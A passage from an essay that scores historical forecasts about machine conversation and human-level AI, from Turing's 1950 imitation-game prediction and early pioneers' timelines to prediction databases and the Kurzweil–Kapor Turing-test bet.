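The online workers identified ELIZA correctly 73% of the time, only three points above Turing's limit. Some interrogators judged it human because it seemed too rude to be an AI, a mistake that people in 2000 had less reason to make. Even so, the forecast was not demanding, since a 1960s chatbot came this close to satisfying it.

Two-party tests are harder to convert, because interrogators also make mistakes about people. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. With equal numbers of machines and people, interrogators would have been right (50.3 + 66) / 2 = 58% of the time. That would meet Turing's 70% limit in 2023, although choosing the best prompt afterwards biases the result in the machine's favour. The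 same calculation gives 72% for ELIZA.

Counting judges' mistakes about people can make the forecast come true early. Copeland mentions ten interviews, published in 1980, that tested whether psychiatrists could tell patients from Parry, Kenneth Colby's computer simulation of paranoia. The judges were wrong in five of the ten, more than Turing's 30%, but in four of those five they had mistaken a person for the computer. The three-party game avoids this problem because an interrogator can only be wrong by choosing the machine as the human.

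The strongest candidate for a date before large language models when Turing's forecast came true is June 2014, when Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges in five minutes that it was human. Critics object that posing as a foreign teenager was a trick, but Turing said on the radio in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man, such as pausing before it answered or making spelling mistakes. The small sample is a better reason for doubt. A scripted chatbot may also need far less storage than a large language model, so 2014 is the only date when every part of the forecast, including the part about storage, might have been true at once.

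Bernardo Gonçalves, a historian of Turing's work, would reject all of these scores. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) argues that a machine specially prepared for the game is not a valid player, and that therefore nobody has ever run a practical Turing test. A lecture from about 1951 gives this some support. In it, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure would be "a gross form of cheating". But his forecast was about programming computers to play the game. He also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Gonçalves reads that passage as rhetoric meant to encourage research on learning machines, but it can also be an invitation to check the result.

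### Speaking of machines thinking

Turing also predicted in 1950 that, by the end of the century, word use and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves reads this as Turing's forecast about the game restated in ordinary language, and takes the 30% to represent life in a culture that has accepted thinking machines. But either forecast could come true without the other. People might say that a chess computer thinks although it cannot converse, or be fooled by a chatbot and still deny that it thinks.

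The claim that machines can think met plenty of contradiction at first. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that when we hear that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language." A participant in the Manchester seminars that Turing attended cited against him a dictionary definition of the time, which contrasted a machine with a being that had life, consciousness and will.

Educated opinion had not settled in Turing's favour by 2000. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000), a review of the first fifty years of debate, described a shift among scientists from the optimism of the 1960s to a recognition of "the immense difficulties that still lie ahead". That judgement concerns progress rather than the use of words, but someone who spoke of machines thinking in that climate could still expect disagreement. In 2012, a caption in the BBC's centenary article *Alan Turing* put "thinking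 machine" in quotation marks and said that scientists had not been able to create one that could pass the test.

Since then, people have come to speak more freely of machines thinking. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) put its title question to a large group of contributors, many of them academics. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offered models with a mode called "thinking". The forecast has probably come true for everyday usage, though later than Turing expected, but it has not come true for educated opinion, which is still divided over whether machines really think. Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, writes that the question has only become more salient since 1950.

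These examples come from people already interested in the subject, so they are weak evidence about general opinion. A poll would be the right way to test a forecast about words and opinions, although Turing dismissed a Gallup poll as an absurd way to decide whether machines can think. It would need separate questions on whether "the computer is thinking" sounds natural and whether people believe it.

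### "At least 100 years"

The BBC recorded the radio discussion on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. Turing appeared with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He described a revised version of his test, in which a jury of people who were not experts on machines would question one contestant at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine would pass if it deceived "a considerable proportion" of the jury.

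Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". In the transcript, Turing replies, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." His answer was probably deliberate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, all four speakers were reading from prepared scripts, and Turing had made more changes to his part than anyone else.

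Scholars disagree about how this fits with the forecast for 2000. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, call it Turing's "modified prediction", as if he had changed his mind. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the start of this century. Copeland thinks Turing was forecasting a more substantial success, in which jurors would be wrong about the machine as often as they are in the man-woman game.

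If Copeland is right, the forecasts are compatible. A machine could fool 30% of interrogators for five minutes in 2000 and still need until 2052 to match a person under open-ended questioning. The 1952 discussion mentions no time limit and gives a minimum wait instead of a date. But its wording fits this reading badly, because a machine that fools 30% of interrogators already stands some chance, and the 1950 game also let interrogators ask about almost anything. Turing may also have grown more doubtful. In a letter from about June 1951, which Gonçalves prints, he told the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that matching what a brain can do would probably take immensely more storage than existed, and "possibly more than we shall ever have".

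The forecast of "at least 100 years" could be proved wrong at any time before 2052 but could not be confirmed until then. Taken literally, it failed in 2025, 27 years early, when GPT-4.5 did much better than stand a chance against non-expert questioners who could ask anything. One could object that the conversations were limited to five minutes, but the fifteen-minute games and the Finnish test of 2026 have weakened that objection.

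Copeland's standard is harder to apply because it requires results from the man-woman game for comparison. Temtsin and colleagues ran that game but tested only GPT-4 Turbo, which nearly everyone identified as a machine. GPT-4.5 would probably meet the standard over five minutes, since a man could match its win rate only if judges chose him over a real woman in nearly three-quarters of games.

Turing therefore expected the easier achievement too early and probably expected the harder one too late. If he held both views at once, he thought they would be at least half a century apart. In 2025, GPT-4.5 achieved the easier one and, on the literal reading, the harder one in the same experiment.

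### Scores for each clause

| Clause | Score | Date and reading |
|---|---|---|
| About fifty years | Missed | 14 years late if Goostman counts; 25 years late in a controlled three-party test |
| A computer can store about 10⁹ bits | Met by 2000 | Ordinary home computers could |
| That much storage is enough for the game | Not shown | Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6,500 times as much at 16 bits per parameter |
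| Average interrogator | Met later | 2025, with students and online workers |
| Five minutes of questioning | Met later | 2014 or 2025; fifteen minutes by 2026 |
| No more than 70% correct | Met later | 2014: 67% for Goostman, from 30 judges; 2025: 27% for GPT-4.5 with a persona |
| People can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | Apparently not met by 2000; only loosely checkable | Probably true of everyday usage since then, but not of considered opinion |
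| At least 100 years with no questions barred (1952) | Probably failed | 2025 on the literal reading; not settled on Copeland's |

### How sure was Turing?

Turing did not state a probability for his 1950 forecast. He wrote only "I believe", and the only percentage in the forecast describes the interrogator's success. If he privately gave the forecast a 55% chance, his Brier score for missing the date would be 0.30, and if he gave it 95%, the score would be 0.90. One miss without a stated probability cannot show that he was overconfident. It also does not show that he was habitually optimistic, because his answer in 1952 seems to have erred in the other direction.

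Turing's other remarks suggest considerable doubt. He described his beliefs as conjectures and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them. He told Worsley that even with enough storage, people might never find the right program. On the radio, he said he was claiming neither that machines could pass the test nor that they could not.

Turing also had a reason to sound more hopeful than he was. Robin Gandy, his friend and former student, remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda, written to persuade philosophers and scientists to take the idea of intelligent computers seriously. Turing may have chosen 2000 partly for that purpose, so it may not have been the year by which he thought his forecast had an even chance of coming true.

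## Were the other AI pioneers too optimistic, and their critics too pessimistic?

Several researchers who followed Turing predicted much shorter timelines than his fifty years, and were wrong by decades. But the famous forecasts come from a handful of people, and a journalist may have invented one of the most quoted. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, the median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years. The critics' record is also mixed. Most gave no dates. Critics did best when they criticised particular methods, and worst when they said that no machine could ever do a task.

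### The Georgetown translation forecast

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" (Jamestown Post-Journal, *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English*, 1954). He added that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. He expected to begin with technical fields, each with its own dictionary.

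Other newspapers printed bolder claims. The New York Herald Tribune reported that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and that a machine would eventually interpret "taxied" and "apron" correctly in a sentence about a pilot who goes home to do housework. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, notes that nobody knows whether these were Dostert's words. According to press text reprinted in Hutchins (1994), IBM planned a special translating machine within three to five years, and the Georgetown linguists believed they could finish their part by then.

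Even the hedged version of Dostert's forecast failed: in 1966, seven years after his later date, an official advisory committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Muehlhauser (2016) reports this finding in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Programs of the early 1960s could give a reader the general idea of a text, but they made frequent errors.

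The 1954 demonstration made the problem look easier than it was. The program knew 250 words and six rules, and its designers chose sentences to suit it. There were no negatives or questions, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The English output was impressively idiomatic within those limits, so observers assumed that extending the same approach would produce a general translator. The Georgetown group got money for a full-scale project in 1956, examined the 1954 coding for a few months, and abandoned it. Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim may have been to attract that money. Other translation researchers were dismissive at the time, so Dostert's views did not represent those of his field.

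### Simon, Good and Minsky

The proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which helped found AI as a field, also has a reputation for optimism. John McCarthy and his co-authors listed language among the abilities they wanted machines to have, but they hoped for "a significant advance" on "one or more" of several problems that summer, according to the passage reprinted in Dr. Dobb's. Their prediction could have come true without any progress on language.

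Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, was bolder. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, he said that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). That range includes conversation, but the speech set no date for it; the ten-year deadlines were for other things, such as a computer chess champion.

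Simon did set a deadline when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this sentence to 1965, as RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does. Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The confusion probably comes from a change of title, since the online reading guide *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* treats his 1960 and 1965 books as one work.

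Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI at all, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in certain jobs, including services that depend on face-to-face contact. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. If machines are a thousand times better than people at arithmetic but only twice as good at waiting tables, it can still make economic sense for people to wait tables. Simon's remark therefore moderates his forecast about jobs, but not his forecast about what machines could do.

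The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to giving a probability. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before 2001. That one miss doesn't show that he was overconfident, because he claimed little better than even odds. But Good also gave dates, and these moved later. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years.

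Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". His most famous forecast comes from a *Life* magazine article of November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected, in three to eight years, a machine that was as intelligent as the average person and could understand Shakespeare and joke.

Minsky vehemently denied this when the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. He called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot that the article was about, and greatly exaggerated what it could do. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that he described things he had never seen. Minsky may still have said something like it, especially since he had been so optimistic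 three years earlier, but the forecast he signed is a fairer test.

The table shows the errors in the forecasts that covered conversation, assuming that machines matched people in typed conversation in 2025, when GPT-4.5 won the three-party test. All of these forecasts required much more than that, so the true errors are at least as large as those shown.

| Forecaster | Made in | Due by | Error |
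|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | At least 45 years too early |
| Good | 1965 | 2000 | At least 25 years too early, at odds only a little better than even |
| Minsky | 1967 | About 1997, taking a generation as 30 years | At least 28 years too early |
| Good | 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | At least 21 years beyond the end of the range |
| Minsky, as reported by Darrach | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Not scored, because Minsky denied saying it |

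### What the critics said machines could not do

The critics' predictions are harder to score. A prediction that machines will never translate can be disproved but not confirmed, and its error can't be measured in years because it gives no date. Other critics said only that existing methods would fail, which is a safer claim and often a more useful one.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, made the first kind of claim in 1961. He argued that translation needs intuition, because the elements of two languages do not correspond one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. He was right that word-for-word substitution would not work. But his argument has failed as a claim about performance, since people now use machine translation every day. Muehlhauser found that Taube had given little reason to think a computer couldn't do something equivalent to intuition.

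The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, and later in the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people understand ambiguous language from its context, without working through explicit rules. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, and many of these statements look wrong now if taken literally, because large language models run on digital computers. But Muehlhauser, who read the 1965 report expecting to side with its detractors, concluded that Dreyfus meant computers programmed with the explicit rules of the time, and that his criticism of those was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

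Some supporters of AI saw the same difficulty. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called language interpretation the "graveyard" of many well-funded translation projects. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". A reader needs to know something about politics to tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second. Michie concluded that translation programs would need a store of knowledge about the world. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write such knowledge down as rules. Large language models later picked up much of this knowledge from text instead of from handwritten rules.

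Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, perhaps has the best record on language among the early sceptics. In 1961 he suggested that efficient translation might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together. Two years later he wrote that first-rate translation would need at least a primitive notion of meaning, a step he called "a rather formidable one". Today's translation systems are programs rather than a new type of computer, but they are neural networks, whose abilities are spread across many simple units much as Shannon imagined. He also expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two without a breakthrough in brain science.

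Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, objected mainly on moral grounds. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers work that calls for wisdom or compassion, even if computers could do it. He also found it hard to see how a program could recognize a shy young man's longing for love in an invitation to dinner, but he said that this did not prove it impossible.

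Other philosophers made claims that no conversation could settle. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We're Predicting AI* that a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute some versions of this argument. GPT-4.5's win rate is therefore not evidence for or against Searle's conclusion.

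John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that amounts to "this machine's logic cannot prove this statement". Armstrong and Sotala object that Lucas treats a real program as a perfect logician, when it might behave more like a person, who makes mistakes and tolerates contradictions. They suggest a weaker, testable version, that self-reference will cause trouble for programmers. Lucas's argument includes no dates.

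### The 1972 poll

The best evidence of what less famous researchers thought is a poll that Michie reported in the same article. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| Time until human-level AI | Share of answers |
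|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Only about a quarter of the respondents gave a period as short as Simon's. The largest group expected to wait more than fifty years, a view found in none of the famous quotations. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022. Almost all the surveys of the next four decades had shorter medians, mostly thirty to forty years. However, the answer choices were far apart, so some people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

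If typed conversation is the only test, the median respondent's prediction was only three years too early. Adult human-level intelligence covers far more than conversation, so the true error is larger, but still small compared with Simon's. The respondents who chose twenty years or less were wrong by 1992. Those who chose more than fifty were right that human-level intelligence would not arrive by 2022.

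The respondents gave single estimates without probabilities, so we cannot measure their calibration. If we treat the shares as a rough group forecast, with a 27% chance by 1992, its Brier score is 0.07, compared with 0.81 for someone who was 90% sure (lower is better). But disagreement within the group doesn't show that each member was uncertain, so all 67 people might have been far too sure of their own answers.

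The poll also came late. By 1972 the researchers had seen the translation projects fail and the first deadlines pass, so their caution is not evidence of what they thought in 1960. There are only scattered signs of doubt from the earlier years. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, more optimistic. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote of the "colossal job that remains to be done".

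### A database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to use data instead of anecdotes. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for AI with human-level cognitive abilities, which would include conversation.

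Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He used only the median answer from a survey, so a poll of dozens of researchers counted the same as one person's remark. Some cases needed more judgement, since "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline.

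The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Even so, according to the paper, 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those that had already failed. They had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback.

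The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it sounds, because two groups can make forecasts equally far ahead and differ completely in accuracy. A twenty-year forecast could be wrong if made in 1960 and right if made in 2005. The design also left out many pessimists, because a critic who called AI impossible gave no date and so did not count among the 95.

### The spreadsheet error

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who studied the same data for the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column saying who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One label in that column, "expert authority", seems to have meant relying on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster's own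 or someone else's. It was applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

Because of the mistake, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Good each counted as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. The paper had in fact compared forecasts that rested on unexplained expert judgement with all the others, which is a much less interesting comparison.

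Armstrong then gave a new breakdown by occupation, shown in the first two columns of figures below. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
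| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups seem to differ, although there are only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. AGI researchers resemble futurists more than they do other AI researchers. We can't yet say whether one kind of expert is more accurate, because nearly all of the predicted dates are still in the future.

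The correction does not affect the wide scatter of predictions, which never depended on who was an expert. The cluster of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead also remains, but it is weaker. Armstrong found that 36% of all predictions fell in that range, compared with only 27% of those by mainstream AI researchers. The evidence against the popular idea that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying also still holds. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

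### Who publishes a forecast?

The predictions in a database like this come from people who chose to speak or whom an interviewer chose to ask. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and editors have more reason to print what they say. To estimate the effect of this selection, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Overall, the gap was around a decade. In one set of interviews, for example, the median date predicted by AI researchers was 2062, compared with 2051 in comparable public statements.

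This estimate is rough, because the groups were small and hard to match. The method may also understate the gap. Someone who says publicly that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it by 2040, but the database can record only 2060. By contrast, most of the surveys asked directly for the date by which AI was more likely than not.

Differences in willingness to publish can distort the record. If the 27% of respondents in the 1972 poll who expected human-level AI within twenty years had been four times as likely as the others to publish a forecast, they would have written about 60% of the published forecasts. A later reader would have thought most of the field shared Simon's view.

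The database is also biased in whom it covers. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version came from the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Many of the futurists talked to one another regularly, so their forecasts are not independent.

### Have AI experts always been too optimistic?

The early public forecasts were certainly too optimistic. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned database gave a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. AI Impacts puts the probability of that happening by chance at 1.6%. But six published predictions cannot represent a whole field, and the 1972 poll had about ten times as many respondents.

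The optimism was also interrupted. In the memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), McCarthy wrote that machines would "ultimately" be able to do any intellectual task, but he gave no date. Four years later he was quoted as saying that it would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser reports that the database's compilers found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

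It is too early to tell whether forecasts made since 2000 were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The median date among mainstream AI researchers in the database was 2051. Typed conversation reached a human standard in 2025, so their dates could still prove too late, but conversation is only one of the abilities they were forecasting.

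## How have Ray Kurzweil's dates and his bet with Mitchell Kapor fared?

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test, and so far that prediction looks good. Language models passed a controlled three-party test in 2025. But his 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor on that date requires two-hour interviews, far longer than the conversations in that test. Kurzweil's predictions about other technologies have been much less accurate, and machines learned to converse in a different way than he expected.

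Kurzweil built a reading machine for blind people and developed commercial speech recognition systems, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He bases his forecasts on a theory that information technology improves exponentially, at a rate steady enough to predict when future inventions will appear.

### From a fifty-year range to a single year

In *Passing the Turing Test*, an extract from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the test "sometime between 2020 and 2070" and warned that his prediction might be no more accurate than Turing's. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* repeats a common account that gives only the start of that range. According to this account, he expected in 1990 that a computer would pass around 2020, and by 2005 he had moved the date to 2029.

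That range applied to an undisputed pass, which he defined as one that "no reasonable person familiar with the field" would question. He expected disputed claims much sooner, probably in the 2000s, followed by decades of argument. He drafted a news story about such a claim, in which critics complain that the judge did not know the state of the art in AI and had too little time. His forecast of disputed claims was slightly early, as the first widely reported one, for Eugene Goostman, came in 2014. Critics did complain about the short conversations.

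An undisputed pass is harder to date, since researchers were still arguing in 2025 about whether anyone had run the test properly. If GPT-4.5's result that year counts, it falls five years into Kurzweil's fifty-year range. That is weak evidence of skill, because the range was wide and he attached no probability to it. Its midpoint, 2045, would have been twenty years too late as a single best guess.

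*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) named a single year, 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date, predicting a pass "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. So the forecast narrowed between 1990 and 1999 and then stayed the same. Kurzweil later remembered the 1990 forecast as "the first half of the 21st century", which ends twenty years earlier than the range he gave.

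Kurzweil knew that a single year could suggest too much precision. In his 1993 magazine column *The virtual book revisited*, he recalled predicting that computers would match the brain's processing power by 2019, and remarked that he should have said 2020 to avoid sounding so exact. He never published a probability for 2029 or a range around it.

A pass in 2025 meets Kurzweil's prediction if he meant 2029 as a deadline. If he meant it as his best guess at the year, the guess was four years too late, still a small error for a forecast made 26 years earlier. Kurzweil says most AI experts at a Stanford conference held after his 1999 book came out thought a pass would take hundreds of years, if it ever happened.

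### Grading the predictions for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019, on subjects from computer chips to roads. Their accuracy shows how well the same method worked on shorter deadlines, though it doesn't directly test the 2029 date.

Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions into 172 statements, and the volunteers marked each one they assessed as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered directly, and a separate group worked through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 judgements on 105 statements.

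| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine direct volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil rated his own predictions much higher. He once counted 102 of 108 as correct (94%), and another time 127 of 147 (86%). His best-known self-assessment is *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Luu, who has reviewed several futurists' records, notes that others often repeat the 86% figure.

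Some of the gap comes from how each side counted. If one prediction fails and three others depended on it, a grader can record four misses or one. The wording was also often vague, and Kurzweil had an obvious reason to interpret it generously. He may also have known about products that the volunteers had never heard of. The volunteers' figures are inexact too. The two groups who graded the predictions for 2009 differed by 12 points, which shows how much the result depends on who is judging.

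The percentages also mix hard predictions with easy ones. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 cars would use "intelligent roads" for long journeys, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so the prediction scored one out of two even though only the easy part was right. Among the predictions for 2019, the volunteers gave the best marks to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of them false and most about virtual reality.

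Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The praise is hard to check without grades for someone else's predictions from 1999. The criticism is better supported, since even the more generous group of volunteers agreed with fewer than half of his predictions for 2009.

Most of Kurzweil's misses came from expecting things too soon. Some readers of the 2020 results suggested that he was right about what would happen but about ten years early, or that he expected change at twice its real speed. Those corrections would move his 1999 forecast for the Turing test from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. But GPT-4.5 passed a short version of the test in 2025, so conversation was an exception to this pattern.

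### The terms of the bet

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, thought 2029 was far too early. In 2002 he and Kurzweil placed the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for predictions about the distant future. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil predicts that one will. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) explained that the stakes count as charitable donations from the day of the bet, so neither man will get any money back.

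They spent months negotiating the rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out in full. Each trial has one computer and three people, known as foils, who try to seem as human as they can. Three judges each interview all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
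- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the three people, after each judge has ranked the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

Suppose the judges rank the computer second, third and first from the bottom, giving it a median rank of 2. If the three people have medians of 4, 2 and 2, the computer meets the second condition, because a tie counts in its favour.

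A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name a delegate, and they choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. The committee picks the judges and the human foils and writes the detailed procedures. The foils must be strangers to the judges, but the judges need not know anything about AI. The committee could therefore choose three judges who know how to provoke a language model or three who have hardly used one, and the third member may well have the deciding vote on that choice.

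Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a test session before 2029, though Kurzweil or a committee member who does so has to find the money for it. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one. If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

The two men can change the general rules by agreement, and if either is unavailable the committee can do so. A change is allowed only if the rules contradict themselves, conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or cannot be carried out. Kapor might argue that a machine that wins by posing as a slangy teenager defeats Turing's purpose, but he would have to persuade Kurzweil as long as both men are available.

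Under the bet's 2002 definitions, a computer may simulate biological neurons but not contain them. Judges and foils must be humans who do not use implants or external computers to enhance their intelligence. This seems to stop a judge from running the transcript through a program that detects AI writing. The restriction could matter, because the statistical classifier in the study by Zhang and colleagues easily spotted a chatbot that human readers found hard to detect.

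All the candidates are allowed to lie about their lives, which makes persona prompts look legitimate unless the committee treats them as cheating. In June 2014, when people congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet because of the chatbot Eugene Goostman, he objected that its persona amounted to a restriction on the conversation. That objection fits poorly with allowing candidates to lie. He also complained that five minutes was too short, and that when he talked to Goostman himself, it repeated itself word for word and could not say how many marbles were in a bowl after he added two to two.

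Kurzweil turned down a victory that newspapers were ready to give him. He had been strict before, writing in the 1993 column that he had asked the Loebner Prize committee to drop the topic of "whimsical conversation" because it was too easy to simulate. His record suggests that he would not claim to have won based on a five-minute game.

The bet was still open in October 2025, when forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

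### The chance of convincing two judges out of three

For the first condition, suppose that each judge independently takes the computer for a person with probability p. The chance that exactly two judges do so is 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who isn't fooled. The chance that all three do so is p³. The computer therefore meets the condition with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

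At p = 0.5, the chance is 0.375 + 0.125, or 50%. At p = 0.73, it is 0.43 + 0.39, or about 82%. Taking a majority of three moves the chance further from one half than p is, so at p = 0.36 it is only about 30%.

The last two values of p are GPT-4.5's win rates in five-minute games with and without a persona. They can't be used directly as its chances in the bet, mainly because the judges make a different decision. In a three-party test, an interrogator who finds both partners robotic must still pick one as the human, so the machine may win. A judge in the bet can call both of them machines.

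The chance rate also differs. If judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a computer and pick one at random, they will call the real computer human three times out of four. That gives p = 0.75 and an 84% chance of meeting the first condition. A rate of 73% is therefore slightly below chance with four candidates, though it is well above chance in a three-party test.

The bet also gives judges two hours with each candidate. The nearest comparison from Jones and Bergen's study is GPT-5's 59% win rate in fifteen-minute games. The interrogators in those games were online workers, and a committee that includes Kapor or his delegate might well insist on experts.

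The three judges also aren't really independent. They interview the same computer and the same three people, so all three may find the same obvious weakness in the computer. If the judges always agreed, the computer would have a 73% chance at p = 0.73, instead of 82%.

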